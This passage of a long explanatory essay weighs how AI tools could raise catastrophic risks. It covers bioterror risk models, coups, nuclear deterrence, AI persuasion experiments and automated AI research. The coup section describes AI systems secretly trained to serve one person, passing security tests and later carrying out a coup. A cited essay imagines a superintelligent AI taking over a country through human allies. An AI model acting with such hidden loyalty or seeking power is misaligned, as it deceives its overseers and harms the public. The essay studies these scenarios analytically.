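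Some people are willing to cause mass death. In the 1970s a small American group called R.I.S.E. wanted to protect nature by destroying most of humanity with biological weapons. Righetti cites the philosopher Émile Torres, who studied people who wish to kill everyone. Torres (2018) found online communities that openly discussed using pathogens and accepted that bystanders would die. Righetti lists doomsday cults, environmental extremists and people who think humans should stop having children among those whose beliefs might motivate an attack.

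However, what people say is a poor guide to what they attempt. Righetti multiplied the number of people with such beliefs by the share of people with other extreme beliefs who act violently on them. He got between 0.00002 and 0.01 attempts per million people a year, a 500-fold range. Secrecy also makes the record of past incidents hard to use. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use it.

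### An estimate for lone attackers

Righetti, a researcher at the AI-governance organisation GovAI, used a more detailed version of the model to estimate the risk that a group of up to five people engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. In his AI scenario, the AI teaches laboratory skills well enough that an extra 10% of science graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza, and it also helps them plan the operation.

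| | Without this AI help | With it, and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | About 1% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of able people rises 11-fold but the risk rises only about 7-fold, because AI mostly adds people who Righetti thinks are much less likely to try than laboratory biologists with PhDs. He estimates 0.3 attempts a year per million of these biologists, compared with 0.03 per million science graduates. He doubles the graduates' rate in the AI scenario because he reasons that people are more likely to try something that might work. Multiplying his central estimates suggests that the PhD biologists account for about 70% of the risk without AI and less than 20% with it.

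Righetti's attempt rates seem to contradict Amodei, who suspects that skilled people have less motive. The two are partly talking about different things, since a biologist may be less murderous than a disturbed loner but still more likely to think of using a virus. The disagreement still matters, because the growth in the number of able people overstates the growth in danger if Righetti is right and understates it if Amodei is.

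Six experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) reviewed Righetti's work. Their median estimates were slightly lower than Righetti's, rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. All these figures rest heavily on judgement and leave out larger groups and states.

Most of the epidemics in the model would not count as catastrophes. Righetti expects them to kill 2.5 million people on average, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. If that range covers 90% of such epidemics, about one in twenty would kill more than 10 million. With AI help, the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by a lone attacker would then be about 0.05%, or roughly one every 2,000 years.

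### If thousands of people could end civilisation

Some writers start from a more extreme assumption, a technology that lets one person destroy civilisation. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses only two inputs. E is the number of people (or groups or states) with the means, and P is the yearly chance that each of them uses it. The chance that civilisation survives y years is

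C(y) = (1 − P)^(E·y),

so it has an even chance of lasting about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

John Sotos, a physician, roughly estimated how large E could become by counting scientists. He found almost 180,000 author names that each appeared on five or more papers about genetic techniques over eight years. If all of them could end civilisation, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so each year, civilisation would have an even chance of ending within about 39 years. He stresses that far fewer people engineer organisms today.

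The result depends on P, which can't be estimated by counting scientists. If P were one in ten billion, the 39 years would become 39,000. Sotos also assumes that the weapon never fails and that every able person is equally likely to use it. His model is therefore most useful for showing how low P would have to be once many people had such a weapon.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom proposes that there is some level of technology at which civilisation would almost certainly be devastated if the world stayed much as it is now. In such a world, states can't reliably prevent crime or solve global problems together, and people have a wide variety of motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. In his thought experiment "easy nukes", individuals or small groups could easily cause nuclear-scale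 destruction.

The misuse model helps explain why reducing the number of willing people might not help in such a world. If attacks are independent and the expected number in a year is λ, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). When λ is 0.04, halving the number of willing people roughly halves the risk, from 3.9% to 2%. When λ is 10, the same reduction still leaves a 99.3% chance of an attack. Bostrom therefore considers much stronger policing and global governance, which carry serious dangers of their own.

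Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe treat the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question in their Aeon essay, *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his reply to Bostrom, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or hacking. A flat trend wouldn't rule out a sudden change, but people who predict one need to explain why AI will make small groups more destructive when textbooks and the internet did not. Amodei answers that AI can respond to a user's particular mistakes.

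### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises a survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to about 0.4% if DNA orders also had to be screened and models whose developers control access had strong safeguards.

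Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but testing showed that a model already had. This doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%, because the experts may have assumed that a model with that score would help greatly in a laboratory, and the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that. They had also misjudged how quickly AI would progress. Their forecast of how safeguards would affect the risk is also a judgement, since nobody had tried those measures together.

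Forecasters disagree more about much worse outcomes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 3%. For human extinction, their figures were 0.01% and 1%. The experts know more biology, but people who already worry about biorisk may be more likely to study it.

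### Thorstad's doubts about extinction

The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at about 1 in 30. In an interview, he said that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people with access to it grows thousands or millions of times larger and could include someone with "omnicidal tendencies". *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad, 2023) opens with that passage and argues that Ord's case does not justify so high an estimate.

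The misuse model shows that the argument about the pool of able people leaves out how likely an attack was to begin with. If the chance was one in a billion, a thousandfold increase in able people raises it to only one in a million. The argument also doesn't show that any pathogen could kill everyone, including people on remote islands who would have time to isolate themselves. Elsewhere in his series, Thorstad cites health researchers and a panel on bioweapons, and concludes that experts widely consider existential biorisk this century to be quite low.

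Critics reply that a few groups of researchers can't establish what most experts believe, and the tournament's biorisk experts did give extinction a 1% chance. Others doubt that past attacks are a good guide to future ones, because attackers will have better tools. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, discusses such attacks in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*.

Thorstad seems right that the case for a risk of extinction is much weaker than the case for a risk of serious attack. His doubts are less reassuring about an attack that kills ten million people, since a pathogen can kill that many without coming close to killing everyone. COVID-19 caused about 20 million excess deaths in three years, according to Righetti, although the great majority of people infected survived.

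### Access controls and defences

Controls on AI models aim to limit how many people are able to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons. Amodei writes that these classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, so a competitor could save money by leaving them out. He also wants the law to require DNA suppliers to screen orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

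These controls on models work only while the dangerous ones stay on their developers' computers. In AISI's cyber tests, models that anyone can download were only months behind the leading ones. If biology is similar, a company can delay misuse only by months. Transformer notes that nobody can roll back a dangerous capability once it is online. In the invented example, an eight-month delay would avoid about 0.026 expected attacks, which is a small gain unless governments use the time to strengthen other defences, such as DNA screening, that still work against someone with a downloaded model.

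Better defences against disease would lower the chance that an attempt succeeds and the number of deaths if it does. Kaufman recommends earlier detection of pathogens that spread unnoticed, cheaper and better protective equipment, and faster testing of vaccines. AI could speed up some of this work. But Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage in biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while defenders have to organise large numbers of people very quickly.

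Sotos gives a more detailed reason for defences to lag. Besides inventing a vaccine, people have to detect the attack, identify the pathogen, test the vaccine, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease takes hold. Leaders have to decide in time, and the next attack may need a different vaccine. Masks and clean indoor air avoid much of this problem because they work against many airborne pathogens without anyone having to identify the pathogen first, and governments can put them in place before an attack.

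## Could AI tools help a state or small group seize power or start a war?

Many people want power, and almost every government wants to be safe from its enemies, so the rarity of would-be mass murderers doesn't protect against a general who wants to rule or a state that wants to disarm its rival. They could use AI to replace the staff a coup depends on, find an enemy's nuclear weapons or win over the public. Coups, nuclear crises and propaganda are much older than AI, so the danger depends on how AI changes them and whether a narrow tool could do so.

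### Replacing the people who could refuse

A coup needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out the new ruler's orders, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

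*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). A head of state or military commander could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only them. A small group, or even one person, could then attempt a coup without persuading anyone else to cooperate.

How broad the AI must be depends on how many different jobs it has to do. Ten thousand copies of a program that flies a drone can replace ten thousand pilots. But a ruler also relies on people who plan operations, repair drones, run power stations and collect taxes, and the people in any job that AI can't do can go on strike. Someone could in principle build a narrow system for every job, much as Drexler imagined for ordinary services, but the people building those systems could refuse too. A general system that can learn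 most jobs avoids much of this difficulty, so Davidson and colleagues write about AI that is more broadly capable than humans.

Seizing power may take a narrower range of skills than keeping it, because keeping it requires governing. Bystanders often obey whoever seems to be winning, so a few thousand armed robots in a capital city might be enough to hold power for the first week.

The replacement staff would need some agency, since running a ministry requires planning, but their goals would come from the ruler. Broad knowledge could make them safer, because a general model might recognise an order to arrest the opposition as illegal and refuse it, if its developers had trained it to. A program that only identifies targets couldn't do this because it has no information about law or politics.

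Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could have its systems trained to serve him or her secretly while appearing to serve the customer. Their example is military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. A crude version would need hardly any agency, since a programmer could hide a code in a drone's software that makes the drone obey a different commander. A subtler version would have to work out how to help the person it secretly served, behave well under testing and wait for an opportunity. It would resemble Carlsmith's strategically aware agent, except that someone would have given it the dangerous objective on purpose.

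Their remaining concern is that a few officials or executives could keep the most capable system to themselves and use its skill at weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking to gain power. Narrow superhuman skill might matter most here, because one hacking tool that nobody else had could disable an army's communications at the critical moment. Restricting access, the usual protection against criminals, makes this problem worse. When OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group, it makes an attack by an outsider less likely but concentrates those abilities in that group. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access among several institutions, which would spread the power but give thieves more places to steal the system from.

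Nobody has staged a coup like this, so the case rests on an argument about why coups fail. One weakness is that replacing an army or a civil service would take years, and everyone could see it happening. The people about to lose their jobs would object, and a careful government would buy its systems from competing suppliers. But the replacement might not look like a plot, because governments could automate for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival's army. An ambitious leader could take advantage of the result later.

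Most coups kill far fewer than ten million people, so a coup leads to catastrophe mainly if the new regime starts a war, commits mass murder or becomes impossible to remove. Obedient AI staff would protect a ruler from disloyal allies, but the ruler would still eventually die. The AI staff could keep the regime going after that only by continuing to pursue the ruler's goals, and they would then be general agents that nobody was directing.

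### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons deters attack by being able to retaliate even if an enemy strikes first. The United States, Russia and China protect this "second-strike capability" by putting some missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find. An AI tool that could find them would need only narrow skill, because it would just have to pick out a submarine in sonar recordings or a truck in satellite pictures. It would need no agency, since commanders would decide what to do with the results.

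In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) argue that an AI tool designed to target a state's nuclear weapons might not have to work to make war more likely. Their RAND paper draws on three workshops in 2017 where AI researchers and nuclear specialists considered the period up to 2040. A state that believes its weapons are vulnerable has reason to use them early in a crisis, before it loses them. This is true even if its rival has no intention of attacking, because the state can't be sure of that. Geist and Lohn add that a tool that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does, presumably because the other side would feel it had to act before the tool was finished.

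They saw signs of this fear in Russia. Its leaders had once planned to rely on mobile missiles, but they began reinvesting in large missiles in fixed silos because they worried that American technology would find the mobile ones. Missiles in silos would be unlikely to survive an attack without their own defences, so Russia seemed to be preparing to launch its missiles while an attack was still under way, which would leave very little time to discover that a warning was false.

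In the late 1980s, an American research project tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missile launchers. Geist and Lohn accept that AI isn't the only threat to nuclear stability, but they think machines may now be able to do the image recognition and sensor analysis that armed forces have wanted for decades. Better tracking could also let a state threaten an enemy's nuclear weapons with accurate conventional ones. This threat is easier to believe because carrying it out would not mean starting a nuclear war.

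#### Would it work?

The workshop participants disagreed about whether AI could let a state track and target its enemy's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought it could. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought the enemy could fool the AI by feeding it misleading data.

Recent studies of submarines are mostly sceptical that they will become easy to find. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that people expect to make the sea transparent, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, could improve detection. He considers that improvement incremental and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) points out that American missile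 submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and that hunting them would be enormously expensive, with a very uncertain result.

Mobile launchers on land may be easier to find, but their owners can use decoys, camouflage and tunnels, or attack the satellites searching for them. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with two researchers, lists these countermeasures and stresses that an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time.

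According to Asia Times, Chinese articles, possibly published with state approval, have described an AI-assisted system that would cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reply that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data about the submarines.

Suppose the claim were true, and each of ten submarines at sea had an independent 5% chance of surviving an attack. The attacker would destroy all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities, so the risk of retaliation should discourage an attack. But the defender would see a 60% chance of losing its whole fleet, or more if one flaw gave all the submarines away, and that fear could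 lead it to do something rash.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes another way a disarming strike could become realistic. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce, so a country with a lead in AI could quickly build what it needed for such a strike while its rivals struggled to build countermeasures. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that even then, a desperate state could deliver a bomb by torpedo or stealth bomber, or smuggle one in beforehand. But it also notes that missile defences would only have to stop the weapons that survived the first strike.

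The AI in this scenario is far from narrow, since it would have to speed up much of a country's research and industry. A sonar program would be much easier to build, but present evidence suggests it would not find enough submarines. The case that narrow AI is dangerous here therefore depends mostly on fear and misjudgement. Geist and Lohn cite missile defence as a historical example of a technology that can drive an arms race even if it doesn't work. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody can say how much an AI tracking tool would add to existing fears. Good technical studies might reduce those fears if governments believed them.

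Even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war between major powers could matter, because such a war could easily kill more than ten million people. Of all the routes to catastrophe, this one requires the least of the AI. The system could be competent at one task, have no goals and do exactly what its operators wanted, and frightened human leaders could still start a nuclear war.

#### An adviser in a crisis

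AI could also affect nuclear war by advising leaders on whether to escalate. This would require much broader abilities than tracking, because the adviser would have to interpret ambiguous information about an enemy's actions. Some of the experts Geist and Lohn describe would say that a computer able to do this better than people could do nearly everything else better too.

An AI adviser that isn't connected to the missiles could still be dangerous if leaders trusted it too soon, or if an enemy hacked it or corrupted its training data. A good one could make war less likely by catching human errors. Leaders have so far been reluctant to hand the launch decision to machines. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic retaliation system but chose a version that kept a person involved in the decision.

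### Winning people over

A would-be ruler who can't replace people might be able to persuade them instead. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that AI might become very persuasive well before anyone built AGI. His examples were chatbots, programs that work out which propaganda suits which audience, "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation, and recommendation feeds. The lasting effects of recommendation feeds on attitudes are still uncertain.

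Kokotajlo expected groups to use these tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. People who already held an ideology would use AI to strengthen their belief in it, and the biggest ideologies would have the most money and data for improving their tools. The world might end up with fewer, more powerful ideologies that were harder to argue with. He expected the change to be gradual, with defences improving too, and did not think AI propaganda was likely to drive the world insane. He worried mainly that people would become worse at noticing and solving shared problems, which could make wars and revolutions more likely.

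The post's subtitle was "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" A reader objected that the post seemed to describe people using AI to gain power over other people, and asked why a system without goals would want to take over. Kokotajlo agreed that the subtitle was a mistake, though he still thought "takeover" could be stretched to cover an ideology that used AI to entrench itself and conquer the world. The reader's description seems better, because people would choose the message and decide what to do with their new followers.

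#### AI against debating champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI was in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

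| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

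The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed its lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it replied almost instantly with 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about equally well, and participants were poor at telling which were false.

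In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI increased donations by 21.3% of the bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by 6.6% of the bonus.

These results support Kokotajlo's view that AI can be superhuman at persuasion without being superhuman at everything. The AI also needed little agency, since the researchers gave it the goal and a strategy. But they used general models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose advantage apparently came from being able to produce many relevant facts on whatever came up. So this narrow task drew on broad knowledge, as with Drexler's perfect translator.

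#### Effects that fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants in the political experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

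An effect that fades can still matter if it lasts until a vote. Suppose a campaign gets a tenth of the electorate to have one such conversation. The average shift across the whole electorate would be about 1.3 points if the conversations took place just before the vote, and about 0.2 if they took place ten months earlier. These are points on a scale of agreement, and the effect on votes could be much smaller.

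Reaching a tenth of the electorate would also be difficult. The participants were paid, whereas most people would not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger online. Rival campaigns would use AI too, and platforms could block automated accounts. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

Getting a soldier to fire on a crowd is also much harder than making someone warmer towards a policy. The experiments provide little evidence about persuading a general, who would probably want to meet in person and would have a lot to lose.

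AI increases the supply of skilled persuaders available for propaganda. A canvasser can talk to only one person at a time, and may refuse to spread a lie or may tell a journalist about it. An AI model can hold millions of conversations at once, and whoever controls it decides what it will argue for. If two rival parties rent the same model, its developer could help one of them by making the model argue less well for the other. Exclusive access to such a model could therefore be as useful to a politician as to a coup leader.

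*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, makes the stronger claim that a superintelligent AI only slightly more persuasive than people could take over a country through human allies. The essay responds to a friend's objection that societies adapt to new tricks and push back. It argues that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all gained enormous power anyway, and that an AI could back several promising allies at once and wait years for a crisis. But this assumes an AI with the strategic skill to choose allies, wait for a crisis and adjust to opponents. A human politician could supply the strategy and use AI only to talk to voters, but would then be much more limited by the 14-minute conversations and fading effects seen in the experiments.

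## Could narrow skill in AI research produce general agents?

An AI system that was good only at building other AI systems might not stay limited for long, because it could help build a successor without its limits. A system that was superhuman only at persuasion or protein design couldn't do this. If automating AI research can lead from narrow tools to general agents, a government that waits for general agents before it acts may find that the important step, the automation of the research, has already happened.

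### From Good's machine to "AI 2027"

The statistician I. J. Good described the basic idea in 1965, in a passage that Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* quotes. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

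Good's machine is general by definition, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. A machine that was better than people at this and incompetent at everything else could start the same process, provided that its successors were even better at design. It would not have to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the improvements can involve many AI systems, the people who work with them and the computers they run on.

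An AI system can help with research without starting an intelligence explosion. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if the gains continue from one system to the next. Each new system must need less work than the last to achieve a similar improvement, or achieve a bigger one with the same resources. If a model writes half the code for its successor, but the successor is no better at finding the next improvement, the process stops.

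Drexler argued in 2019 that rapid AI progress does not require agency. AI research consists of tasks such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these tasks requires competence at everything, so developers could automate them one at a time with specialised tools. This process could produce general agents without using any. He added that even in the classic story of a self-improving agent, the machine becomes good at AI development before it learns to understand the world well or plan to seize control. Its developers would therefore have a powerful research tool before they had a dangerous agent, and could choose what to build with it.

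*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, is less reassuring. In it, AI first becomes better than the best human programmers. This speeds up the research that leads to AI better than the best human AI researchers, which then leads to AI that is superhuman at all mental work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay that disputes this sequence, quotes Kokotajlo and his co-authors as expecting the rest of the sequence to take one year once coding is fully automated. According to the technology company Apolo, Kokotajlo and a co-author judged in February 2026 that the measurable trends had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace during 2025, and that AI had sped up AI research less than they expected.

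Unlike the systems in Drexler's account, the AI systems in *AI 2027* are general agents from the beginning, and coding and research are only the first skills at which they become superhuman. So even if the scenario proved accurate, it would not show that a set of narrow tools could produce a general agent.

### When each improvement makes the next one faster

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating once AI did the research. Better software gives a company more and better AI researchers, which speeds up progress, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later improvements take more work.

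Which force wins depends on a number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research, meaning all the research anyone has done so far, doubles once. Each new doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI researchers now work twice as fast, because their software is twice as efficient. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

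times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, this comes to about 0.89, so the doublings get faster and faster. If r is 0.7, it comes to about 1.35, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

The table illustrates this with an invented figure of six months for the first doubling. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
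|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 27 years |

Good's word "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, since a machine could take over all AI research and still make slower and slower progress. Eth and Davidson think the evidence on how research has improved AI algorithms suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But r could change, and an explosion that starts with r at 1.2 would fade if good ideas began to run out.

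*From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the amount of research grows quickly enough. It cites a study that found falling research productivity across many industries, a trend people sometimes raise as an objection. The number of AI systems doing research could grow very quickly because companies can copy them. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a 2026 paper by Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from several AI companies. According to the report, the paper says full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the leading models.

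### The slowest part of the work

Eth and Davidson assume in their calculation that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, while people do the remaining 20% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 20 days of human work and 8 days of AI work, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI finished its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which is five times as fast.

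Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck. Such a limit lasts only until AI can do the slow part too, and then another part of the work becomes the slowest.

Experiments may be harder to speed up, because they need computing power as well as labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers' ideas would have to wait to be tested.

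Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, have raised several such objections. Anson Ho and a co-author have argued that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back automated research. According to the title of a July 2026 analysis by Phil Trammell, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), "parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity" even after research is fully automatic. Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so a thousand researchers working in parallel can't finish a thousand steps in the time one takes.

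Training time also limits the pace of progress. If every new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, there can be at most four generations a year, however quickly AI does everything else. Eth and Davidson think developers could work around this. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both might keep getting faster as the software improves. Nobody knows how far this would go. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power.

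Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may improve only some of the software that AI development depends on. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Total computing use can never fall below half its original level, so overall efficiency can at most double. People might mistake the early, short-lived gains for the start of an explosion.

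Research judgement could be another limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides AI development into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) observes in *Automating AI Research* that much of what AI researchers do breaks down into tasks of a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that current models can work independently for that long. An AI that does these tasks quickly but has poor judgement may only carry out bad ideas faster.

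### How far automation had gone by autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes full autonomy as finding a problem, deciding how to address it, developing and testing a solution, and putting it into use without human involvement.

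Anthropic rated its own work using internal messages and documents, and outsiders can't check the result. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did that quarter of the work ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the research overall would go only about 1.3 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

Coding has sped up far more than research has, as Amdahl's law would predict. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. But in its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show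 Early Signs*, 2026).

Anthropic's claims have since become less cautious. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that the company acknowledged that its progress could be twice as fast as in 2024–2025. This may be compatible with the August report, which compared research with AI's help to research without it. The newer statement compares two periods, and a company can also speed up because it has more staff and chips.

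METR tried to separate these causes using data from inside Anthropic. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration that began in late 2025. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This is probably the best outside evidence that the feedback has begun, but it depends on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of AI ability. METR has been sceptical of Anthropic's evidence before. In May 2026 it criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and vague questions, but also warned that research could speed up a lot before AI did all of it.

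OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". InfoCom reports that OpenAI's systems regularly completed research tasks that would have taken its staff days. Sceptics argued from OpenAI's figures that AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process, and could not do all of those reliably.

The evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. Cunningham et al. cite a 2025 study by Si et al. in which AI systems' ideas for AI research got high ratings compared with people's. They also cite Trehan and Chopra, who found in 2026 that AI had weaknesses in both research taste and carrying out ideas.

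#### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. That puts r at about 1, meaning that doubling efficiency takes roughly a doubling of research effort.

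For the process to sustain itself, a model that scores 4.5 points higher must therefore make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. The researchers estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents launched, which would raise productivity by only about 50% over 4.5 points. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, although it has been getting stronger.

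The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks self-sustaining feedback is much further off. He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply less than twice as strong. Naam admits that he may be wrong and that forecasters have often underestimated AI. Both calculations rely on weak data, because companies do not publish what share of their research budget they spend on running AI researchers, and that share may be changing very quickly. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

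But METR's report moved some forecasts earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the group behind *AI 2027* brought its predicted dates forward. He gives slightly less than even odds that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. He treats AI that can do every digital task as a separate, more demanding milestone.

### Is AI research a narrow skill?

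The systems that now do AI research are general language models, so the 2026 figures are weak evidence of what a narrow tool could do. But some parts of the work seem suitable for a narrow tool. Making code run faster on a particular chip, for example, requires knowledge of the code and the chip, and a computer can check the result. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

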